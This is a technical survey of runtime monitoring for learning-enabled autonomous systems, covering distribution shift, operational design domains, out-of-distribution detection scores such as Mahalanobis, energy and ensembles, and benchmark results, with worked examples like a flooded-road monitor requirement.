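# Runtime monitoring and adaptation of autonomous systems outside their training conditions

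## What it means to operate outside the training distribution

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots depend on software that engineers build by fitting a model to examples, such as street images with the pedestrians marked or recordings of people driving. A part of the system built this way is called a learning-enabled component. It tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples, but there are few guarantees about how it will behave on other inputs. Runtime monitoring means watching such a system while it operates. A component called the runtime monitor raises an alarm when safe operation is in doubt, and a behaviour called the fallback then takes over, such as slowing down, stopping, turning back or asking a person. Adaptation means changing the system, for instance by adjusting the trained model, so that it works in the new conditions.

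Runtime monitoring came from fault-tolerant control, where engineers had long added simple supervisors, with names like "safety bag" and "safety kernel", to check a machine's decisions and correct dangerous ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) explains that these supervisors usually assumed the machine perceived its surroundings correctly. A factory robot, for example, could compare its braking distance with a laser reading and stop in time. But an emergency brake that must treat a pedestrian differently from a moving car needs a neural network to tell them apart, and the network can be wrong with high confidence.

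### From sensor to steering wheel

When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) record the street. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction software estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path. A controller then converts the path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, summarize this process as sense, understand, decide and act, and place the learned models in the middle two stages. Controllers can use learned models too. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose flight controller relies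 on a learned model of the drone's dynamics.

Some robots use a single network instead of a modular chain. Sinha and colleagues' other example is a household robot arm whose network takes in observations and outputs movements. If such a network also takes a written instruction, it is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. An engineer can monitor a modular chain by checking the list of objects that perception passes to planning against a second sensor, but a single network may have no such intermediate output to check.

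Robotaxis now fall between the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, describes a sensor fusion encoder that turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside it for scenes that need interpretation. The post gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the car should take another route even if the lane is physically clear. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the vision-language side as close to what Tesla and Wayve describe, and calls Waymo's system a hybrid because of the separate encoder.

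Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, and that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is also "AI-based", so learning is used both to propose trajectories and to check them. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or what it misses.

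### Why a good test score says little about other data

Engineers normally judge a model on held-out data, meaning examples that they set aside before training. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. Engineers want to know the true risk, which is the average loss over everything the system will encounter in service, but they can only compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples they have. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that with enough examples the empirical risk converges to the true risk, provided that the examples and the inputs in service come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the test score is still a correct average for the distribution the test examples came from, but not for the inputs in service.

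*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines a system as acceptably safe if the probability of a bad output, weighted by how often each input occurs in operation, stays under an agreed limit. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for city driving, so any measured failure rate depends on an assumption about them. The simplest estimate treats all inputs as equally likely.

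A detector's overall miss rate can rise sharply when only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. On a test set in which 95% of the pedestrians appear in daylight, it misses just under 2%. If the operator then starts a late service and half the pedestrians appear in the dark, the same detector misses 10.5%.

Tests on simulated robot arms show how sharply performance can fall outside the training distribution. LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark for VLA models, with tasks such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and strong models succeed in over 90% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice. They varied the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction, the task and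 the surroundings, and ran three models (OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5) for 50 episodes per task. Changing the positions reduced success to close to zero. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units. pi0.5 continued to have some success up to roughly 0.4 units, and in one suite of tasks its success rate was 0.38 while the other two models' was zero.

When it failed, the arm seemed to be replaying movements from its training. When the experimenters replaced the bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty space where the bottle had usually stood. The arm also moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the real instruction with random letters.

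LIBERO is an extreme case. Its test set is so close to its training set that it could hardly expose memorised movements, whereas a car company's held-out data will cover far more. Later results are better, though very uneven. *RageVLA* (2026) puts recent averages on the original tasks well above 90% but finds that earlier strong models still score near zero when objects move or the task changes. Even a robustness score covers only the kinds of change included in it, and results can differ widely between them. On LIBERO-Plus, a related benchmark that varies seven conditions separately, the policy proposed in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in 88.1% of attempts under sensor noise but only 9.8% after a change of camera position. The policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which expresses movements in a frame of reference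 that depends on the current observation, reaches 69.7% with a moved camera and 98.3% under changed lighting.

### Forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data a system encounters in operation and the data used to develop it. It takes several forms, which can be distinguished using x for the input (such as a camera image), y for the correct answer (pedestrian or no pedestrian) and p for how often particular inputs and answers occur.

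In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), stays the same. The usual example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Hodge and colleagues add fog thicker than the designers anticipated, a camera that has begun to blur, and a car designed for US roads but imported to Britain. A person in the road at night is still a person, but training fitted the model to bright images and did little to constrain its output on dark ones.

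In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes while its appearance, p(x | y), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector deployed in a country with more pedestrians. The detector can do worse there even though pedestrians look the same, because the odds that an ambiguous shape is a pedestrian depend on how common pedestrians are. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times better the shape fits a pedestrian than anything else. Suppose it fits ten times better. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, the resulting odds are 1 to 10, and a detector that rejects the shape is right ten times out of eleven. If the prior odds rise to 1 to 10, the resulting odds are even, and the same rejection is wrong half the time.

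Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different correct output. For example, a controller may have learned how far from an obstacle to start braking at a given speed, but on worn tyres it must start earlier at that speed. The cause is often a quantity that the model does not receive as an input, such as tyre friction in this case. If the images still look normal, a monitor that inspects only images cannot detect the shift.

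Papers use these terms inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which Tamang and colleagues call "semantic shift". Ferreira and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for familiar things in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats for a detector trained on summer data. They call a dog on the road a novelty if the model has no class for dogs. This last distinction matters in practice because a model without a dog class cannot classify the dog correctly, even from a cleaner image.

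Engineers shuffle training images across many trips and many kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has one kind, as Sinha and colleagues observe, so errors cluster in time. A detector that misses an occasional frame may do no harm, but if the same number of misses occur during one foggy drive, it can fail to detect a pedestrian until it is too late to brake. The system's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If a drone gathers data on how others react to it while flying slowly, and then flies aggressively, its model of those reactions may be badly wrong.

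### The world, the design domain and the model

Hodge and colleagues use nested regions to describe how a car's situation at a given moment relates to its design and training. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. Inside it is C, the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which the system is designed to operate. Inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the trained model has captured. M contains gaps, labeled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or how it was trained.

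Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C, since nobody designed the car for Chinese roads. A rare European sign with few training images lies inside C but outside M. The example for B is a sign that the model failed to learn because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, which happened to work poorly for this sign.

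| Sign in front of the car | Inside the ODD? | Well covered by the training data? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common European sign | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Chinese sign | No | No | Perhaps |
| Rare European sign | Yes | No | Often not |
| European sign lost in training | Yes | It can be | No |

A car can be outside its ODD, outside its training data, or relying on a wrong model output, and any one of these can happen without the others. China's stop sign is a red octagon much like Europe's, so the detector may well classify it correctly even though China is outside the car's ODD. The sign lost in training is the opposite case, because the detector gets an ordinary sign on an ordinary road wrong.

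Sinha and colleagues point out that even when the training and deployment distributions are identical, a model can fail on inputs that its finite training set barely contained. A rare road sign, for example, may be just as rare on the road as in the training data, yet the model may misread it because it had so few examples to learn from. The overall test score won't reveal the problem, because if the sign appears in one of 10,000 test images, misreading it every time lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

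Only the border of C is written down, and a car can check much of it with a map, a clock and a rain sensor. As Ferreira and colleagues put it, a model that learns from examples lacks a well-defined specification, so a monitor has to estimate the model's limits from data. Hodge and colleagues call everything outside M, as well as the holes in it, out-of-distribution (OOD). In the narrower sense, an OOD input is one unlike the training data, whether or not it causes an error. Some of B is not OOD in this sense. A wider ODD does not make the problem easier. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, C and W coincide, but the monitor still has to estimate the borders of M and B.

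### From the alarm to a new safety argument

Protection against these problems follows a natural order: detect the unfamiliar condition, decide whether it is dangerous, fall back to safer behavior, adapt the system, and re-establish assurance that it is safe. Suppose a car drives into fog thicker than any in its training data. The monitor computes a score from the images, and the score passes a threshold. The system must then decide whether the fog endangers this car on this road, since an unusual input need not cause a failure. If it does, the car slows or pulls over, or a switch hands control to a simpler, previously checked controller. Detection, decision and fallback must finish within seconds, or sooner at high speed.

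Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales for adaptation: a single decision, a whole trip, and the months in which a company collects data, retrains and redeploys. Waymo describes an improvement loop on the slowest of these. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, engineers' tools generate better alternatives as training data, a simulator tests the retrained driving software, and the company releases it only after a safety review. Updating the model while the car is moving would allow a much faster response, but the changes would not go through that review.

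Re-assurance means showing that the changed system is still safe. This usually requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claims hold for a particular ODD and model. Hodge and colleagues note that when conditions change permanently, the operator may have to retrain the model, redefine the ODD and revise the safety case. The monitor may also need retraining, because it learned what counts as normal from the old data.

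## Deciding what a monitor must detect

Safety engineers turn a hazard into a condition that a monitor can check, a process Ferreira and colleagues describe in two steps. A hazard analysis first produces an objective in ordinary language, for example that a robot platform must not collide with a human. Engineers then rewrite the objective in terms of quantities the monitor can observe, such as the factory robot's braking distance and laser reading.

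The second step is harder for an emergency braking system that must tell pedestrians from cars, because nobody knows how to write that requirement as a rule about pixels. Engineers must therefore choose something else for the monitor to detect: an ODD condition that a sensor measures directly, an unusual input, an error by the learned component, or an impending violation of a safety property by the whole vehicle.

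| Target | What engineers must know in advance | What the monitor misses | What it flags needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD condition | The relevant conditions, their limits and a way to measure each | Errors in permitted conditions; hazards nobody listed | Excluded conditions that the system would have handled |
| Unusual input | What normal inputs look like | Errors on inputs that look normal | Unusual inputs that the model gets right |
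| Component error | The correct outputs for a set of test inputs | Kinds of error absent from the tests; danger that arises from correct outputs | Errors that make no difference to the driving |
| Coming safety violation | The safety property, the plan, and how the vehicle and others move | Objects that no sensor registers; movements the prediction gets wrong | Dangers that would have passed, such as a pedestrian who stops at the kerb |

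### Writing ODD conditions that software can check

Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a specification published by the British standards body BSI, divides the ODD into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. The specification requires the driving system to monitor these attributes while it drives. Limits can depend on each other. In one of Khastgir's examples, a car may travel at up to 70 mph without rain but only 40 mph with it. If r is the rainfall rate and v is the speed in mph, software can check the rule as

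(r = 0 and v ≤ 70) or (r > 0 and v ≤ 40).

A car travelling at 55 mph when rain begins breaks the rule, and it can comply again by slowing down.

Khastgir's taxonomy contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) has since turned the British document into a guide to that standard. The standard's public draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), sets rules for naming the attributes and formatting an ODD definition, but it does not cover how a vehicle should monitor those attributes.

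Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the ISO taxonomy into code using Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. For example, their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and requires the engineer to state which side of the road traffic uses. These checks find mistakes in the written ODD before anyone deploys the car. The tool *VeriODD* (2025) compares the ODD with a description of current conditions by translating both into logical formulas and using a solver to determine whether the formulas can all be true together.

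The person writing the ODD must also decide how to treat conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two modes in OpenODD, an industry format. The restrictive mode excludes anything unspecified, and the permissive mode includes it. A restrictive ODD that does not mention floods therefore excludes them, but the car will still drive into one unless some component can recognise it.

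In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured what an ODD monitor catches. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and defined the permitted positions and angles as a cone around the approach path. They discarded the 36% of the 12,212 images in the public training set that lay outside the cone. On 2,212 test images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, but the network was right on more than three quarters of those, and most of its errors occurred inside the cone. The operator may still want these images rejected, because a safety case that covers only the cone contains no evidence about images outside it.

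### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An operational design domain monitor cannot detect that a model has misread an ordinary sign on an ordinary road. Many researchers have instead built monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs, assuming that a model works well on data like its training data and badly on other data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting these inputs is a stand-in for the real task, which is to reject the model's wrong outputs.

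They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. The scope belongs to one particular model, so it changes whenever engineers retrain, whereas an input's OOD status depends on the training data alone. The two sets differ in both directions, since a model can be right on an OOD input and wrong on an in-distribution one.

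The boundary of "OOD" is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy at each step. It was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A monitor's test score depends on which of these sets someone decides to count as OOD. It is much clearer whether the classifier was right about an image, provided the image has a correct label.

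Their main experiment measured how much protection a perfect OOD detector would give. They took three standard image collections as in-distribution data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained unknown classes, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. They tested each pairing on two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. They simulated the perfect detector by using the true labels to reject every OOD image and accept every other one.

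Even with unknown classes, where the network cannot be right, the detector's median recall (the share of the network's errors that it caught) was below 0.93. In most of these scenarios, it therefore missed more than 7% of errors, and every error it missed was on an in-distribution image. With altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

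The 7% figure depends heavily on the mix of images in the test. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. With 10,000 images of unknown classes added, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 added, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. If unknown objects are rare on a vehicle's route, the detector's share of caught errors could be far below its share on the benchmark.

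Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios by how well they separated OOD from in-distribution images and by how well they caught errors. The monitor Outside-the-Box, which checks whether the network's internal values fall within ranges recorded in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at OOD detection.

A monitor that is better at detecting OOD inputs can be worse at detecting errors. In an invented example, a test contains 900 clear images, with 30 errors, and 100 foggy ones, with 40 errors. Monitor A flags every foggy image and nothing else. Its OOD score is perfect, but it catches only 40 of the 70 errors and rejects 60 correct outputs. Monitor B flags the 40 errors in fog, 20 of the errors in clear images and 10 clear images that the model got right. It catches 60 of the 70 errors and rejects only 10 correct outputs,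 but its OOD score is much worse than A's because it flags only 40 of the 100 foggy images, and the 30 clear images it flags count as false alarms.

In the same work, one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe input. Leaving such images out slightly improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box, raising its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77 and hardly changing its precision.

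### The case for detecting novelty anyway

Engineers can build a novelty detector without examples of failure, which matters when failures are rare or too dangerous to stage. The monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested also learned only from training data, and the dispute is about how to score them. Scoring monitors on how well they detect errors requires a test set that contains errors, but people can only collect the conditions they think of. A monitor tuned on rain, fog and glare may score very well and still miss a collapsed road. A novelty detector might flag the collapse because the image looks unusual, although nobody can test this ability in advance for everything unusual. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD data in tests of error detection.

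The runway experiment, which Guérin co-authored, gives this argument some support. Dario and colleagues built a simple input monitor that measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme relative to the training set. They compared it with a monitor that reads the detector's internal values, much as Outside-the-Box does. Then they corrupted the test images. The percentages below are shares of all images in each test.

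| Test images | Detector wrong | Errors left by input monitor | Errors left by internal monitor | Correct outputs rejected by input monitor | Correct outputs rejected by internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 20.4% | 58.7% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 18.4% | 8.5% |

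On the original images, the internal monitor did better because it caught about as many errors as the input monitor with less than half the needless rejections. Under strong noise, the internal monitor was nearly useless, while the input monitor rejected every image. But noise and fog change the statistics that the input monitor measures, so these tests favoured it. Both monitors missed medium frosted blur. In medium fog, the input monitor also rejected most of the images on which the detector was correct, so an aircraft that relied on this monitor would often lose its runway detector in fog that the detector could handle.

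Together, the ODD, input and internal monitors reduced the errors on the original images from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

Papers define "out-of-model-scope" differently, so comparing such results requires checking what the label means in each. Dario and colleagues apply it to monitors that read the model's internal values or outputs, whereas Guérin and colleagues used it for inputs on which the model is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model's prediction relies on.

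### When a perception error matters

A perfect error detector would still raise alarms that a vehicle does not need. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. The danger from a given perception error also depends on the drone's plan. A missed tree beside the route may not matter until the drone turns towards it.

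Sinha and colleagues therefore treat a model's uncertainty about an input as a first step, and want the monitor to determine how an error would affect later decisions. That effect also depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and its detector processes ten images a second. The car loses 1.5 metres of braking room if the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, and 30 metres if it misses the pedestrian in 20 images in a row, which may be all the room the car had to stop.

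The fourth target takes these things into account. The monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a safety property, such as a minimum distance to any person. Safety forecasting, covered in the section on predicting failure, is one way to do this, but the forecast needs a description of the surroundings. If it uses the planner's list of objects, and the detector has left the tree off that list, the forecast will show a clear path. Sinha and colleagues suggest using sensors that the monitored model does not use. An independent distance measurement could reveal the tree even if it could not identify it.

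A robot also has to act after the alarm. A drone flying towards a tree, for example, cannot just reject an image and wait for a better one. The monitor must raise the alarm while a fallback is still possible, so a requirement must specify how early to warn as well as what condition to detect.

### Standing water on a road

Suppose a driverless car may stall or lose control in water more than 10 centimetres deep. Flooded roads have led Waymo to issue a recall, which a later section describes. The safety objective is to keep the car out of such water, and each of the four targets leads to a different monitor.

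An ODD monitor could stop service when rainfall passes a limit, or close roads that a map marks as prone to flooding. This needs only a rain sensor and a map. But the heavy rain that causes a surface flood usually lasts less than six hours, and the water can remain much longer. A burst pipe can also flood a road on a dry day. The monitor would also stop cars unnecessarily on well-drained roads. The ISO draft lists rainfall and road surface as separate attributes, so an ODD could exclude flooded surfaces directly. But a rain sensor cannot check that condition, and the component that recognises water on the road may itself be learned.

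A monitor for unusual inputs might flag a flooded street even if nobody had thought of floods, provided the training images contained nothing similar. But those images probably include many wet roads, and deep water can look much like a shallow puddle. The monitor may rate low sun on a dry road as more unusual than a flood.

If the monitor is meant to detect errors by the learned component, engineers must first decide which outputs are correct. Suppose the component labels each part of the image as road or not road, and wet road was labelled as road in its training data. The component then labels a flooded lane as road, which matches its specification, so the monitor has no error to detect and the car drives into the water. Adding a class for standing water would solve this, but the monitor would then also raise an alarm when the component misses a puddle in a lane the car will never use.

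A monitor for the safety violation checks whether the planned path crosses water that is too deep, and whether the car can still stop. It ignores the puddle in the other lane. It needs the path, the position of the water, an estimate of its depth and the braking distance on a wet road. Cameras rarely show how deep water is, so the car may have to treat water of unknown depth as deep and make some needless stops.

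The requirement should use this last target because it is the closest to the objective. The monitor can still combine rain data, maps, novelty scores and a water detector as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the car travels at no more than 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), begins braking one second after the alarm and slows by 4 metres per second every second. At top speed, it covers 20 metres before braking and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs the alarm 70 metres, or 3.5 seconds, before the water. At lower speeds, 3.5 seconds is more than enough. If a bend or darkness hides the road 70 metres ahead, the car must travel more slowly.

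The permitted miss rate follows from how often the car meets the hazard. If the planned path would lead into deep water once in 100,000 kilometres, and the operator accepts one entry in 10 million kilometres, the monitor may miss one encounter in 100, assuming that the fallback always works. For false alarms, one in 20,000 kilometres means that a car driving 200 kilometres a day stops needlessly about once in 100 days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have ten needless stops a day. If the operator can accept that, the requirement reads:

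> While the vehicle travels at up to 20 m/s, the monitor shall raise an alarm if water more than 10 cm deep lies across the planned path. The alarm shall come at least 3.5 seconds before the vehicle would reach the water at its current speed. The monitor shall miss no more than 1 in 100 such encounters, and a late alarm counts as a miss. It shall raise no more than one false alarm per 20,000 km. An alarm is false if the vehicle could have followed its planned path without entering water more than 10 cm deep.

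## Detecting unusual inputs, one at a time and over time

A monitor for unusual inputs needs a score that is low for inputs like the training data and high for others. Engineers can compute this score from the camera image, from values inside the monitored network, or from the network's outputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts existing monitors into these three groups and concludes that no single monitor covers every kind of error. Some of the scores below are usually defined the opposite way, but here a higher score always means a more unusual input.

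### Scores from the image itself

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Engineers train it on the same images as the component they want to monitor. It learns to rebuild images of that kind and tends to do badly on others, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values and x̂ is the rebuilt image. The monitor subtracts x̂ from x pixel by pixel, squares each difference and adds up the squares.

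Detecting unusual inputs with an autoencoder requires running a second network on every frame. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) measured about 3 milliseconds per reconstruction on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 4 for the network they monitored. When the method fails, the usual reason is that the reconstruction error depends partly on how hard an image is to reproduce. In one of the paper's simulated drives in ordinary weather, the score rose as the car passed a speed limit sign because the autoencoder could not reproduce the sign accurately. Smooth fog can be easy to reproduce, so it may get a low score even if the training images contained none.

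### Scores from inside the network

An image network turns each picture into a list of internal values, or features, before it produces an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new list of features z lies from the training data, allowing for the way the features normally vary:

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

μ is the average feature list over the training images. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. For a classifier, the monitor usually computes the distance to each class and keeps the smallest.

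Suppose a network has only two features, one for the brightness of the road and one for the brightness of the sky. Both average 10 in the training images, both have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3.2, since a bright road usually comes with a bright sky. If a and b are the two deviations from the average, the formula becomes

s = (4a² − 2 × 3.2ab + 4b²) / (4² − 3.2²).

An image with road 12 and sky 12 has a = 2 and b = 2, so its score is (16 − 25.6 + 16) / 5.76 = 1.1. An image with road 12 and sky 8, perhaps a road lit by headlights, has a = 2 and b = −2, so its score is (16 + 25.6 + 16) / 5.76 = 10. The two images are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 57% of training images would score above 1.1, but only 0.7% would score above 10.

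With 2,048 features, the calculation takes about four million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the work that ResNet-50, a common image network with that many features, does on one image. The formula assumes that training features form a single oval cloud around each average, but real clouds have other shapes, so a new image can fall in an empty region that the formula treats as normal.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption:

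s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest feature list in the training set. The monitor has to store the training set and search it for every frame. When Cai and Koutsoukos compared raw pixels with 8,160 stored images, each frame took about 2.1 seconds, while the camera delivered a new one every 50 milliseconds. Features are much cheaper to compare, since 2,048 numbers replace the 150,528 pixel values of their images. The score tends to raise false alarms on legitimate but rare scenes. If the training set contains five snowy streets and k is 10, even a perfectly ordinary snowy street has a distant tenth neighbour.

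A cheaper method records the lowest and highest value, lⱼ and uⱼ, that each internal unit j reached during training. The score is the number of units outside their range:

s(z) = number of units j with zⱼ < lⱼ or zⱼ > uⱼ

This is the idea behind Outside-the-Box, the monitor that did well at catching errors in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues. It takes two comparisons per unit. But the ranges together form a box that can include unusual combinations of values. If road and sky brightness both ranged from 5 to 15 in training, the headlit road at (12, 8) falls inside the box, though that combination is rare. Some monitors therefore group the training images and draw a smaller box around each group. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such monitor for object detectors that adds very little computation. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*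 (2026) tests how the choice of grouping, layer and recorded statistic affects the result. The layer can matter a good deal. For example, in a lidar-based detector that Schotschneider and colleagues discuss, values from early layers revealed missed objects better than values from the last layer.

### Scores from the output

A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The simplest output score is one minus the largest probability:

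s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Flagging inputs whose highest softmax probability is low takes almost no extra computation because the network computes the probabilities anyway. This method fails when the network assigns a high probability to a wrong class. Softmax only compares the known classes with each other, so an animal that looks slightly like a dog and nothing like a car or a bicycle can receive a high dog probability.

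The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

s(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Suppose one image gives the logits 9, 2 and 1, and another gives 5, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the largest probability is 99.9% for both. The energy scores are −9.0 and −5.0, and the higher score marks the second image as more unusual because its logits are all lower. An unfamiliar object that produces a large logit for a known class still gets a low energy score.

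An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Its score is how much they disagree. For M networks that each estimate a distance, with average estimate ȳ, it is the variance

s(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)².

Estimates of 40, 41 and 42 metres have a variance of 0.7, while estimates of 28, 41 and 54 metres have a variance of 113. The method requires M complete networks. It typically fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer, which is likely when they all learned from the same images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that ensembles get worse at separating unusual inputs as the training set grows, because their disagreement reflects how weakly the training data constrain the answer, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. If so, this monitor could weaken as a company collects more data, even while the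 driving improves.

### What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks mix known test images with images of classes absent from training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so 50% is no better than chance. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of known images through.

OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for image classifiers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods on it, using "near" sets that are hard to tell from the known images and "far" sets that are easier. These are their AUROC figures for a ResNet-50 that knows the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection:

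| Score | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the near sets. The relative version subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, which removes variation that every class shares. No method performed best on every collection. Part of the gap between near and far sets exists because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by how difficult they were for the detectors. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures where the sets were grouped by content, maximum softmax probability did slightly better on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

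Newer methods still show the gap between far and near sets on ImageNet. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that compares images with text, and adds texts for things outside the known classes. Its AUROC is 96.7% on Textures, a far set, and 84.2% on NINCO, a near one. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepts 18% of the Textures images and 61% of the NINCO images.

The hardest recent test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These images had already fooled the people who checked the labels when ImageNet was built. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best combination of network and score had an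 FPR95 of 64.4%, and ResNet-50 with its best score had 80.2%.

Unusual images that resemble the training data are harder to flag because their scores overlap with those of normal images. Suppose normal images' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If remote images average 4 with the same spread, the monitor misses about 1% of them. If near images average 1, it misses 74%, and no choice of threshold removes the overlap. Training adds to the problem because a classifier learns to give all dogs similar features regardless of breed. A fox shares most of those features, so the classifier may place it among the dogs. Changing the training can help somewhat. *BootOOD* (2025), which exposes the network to synthetic unusual samples, made its largest gains on near sets.

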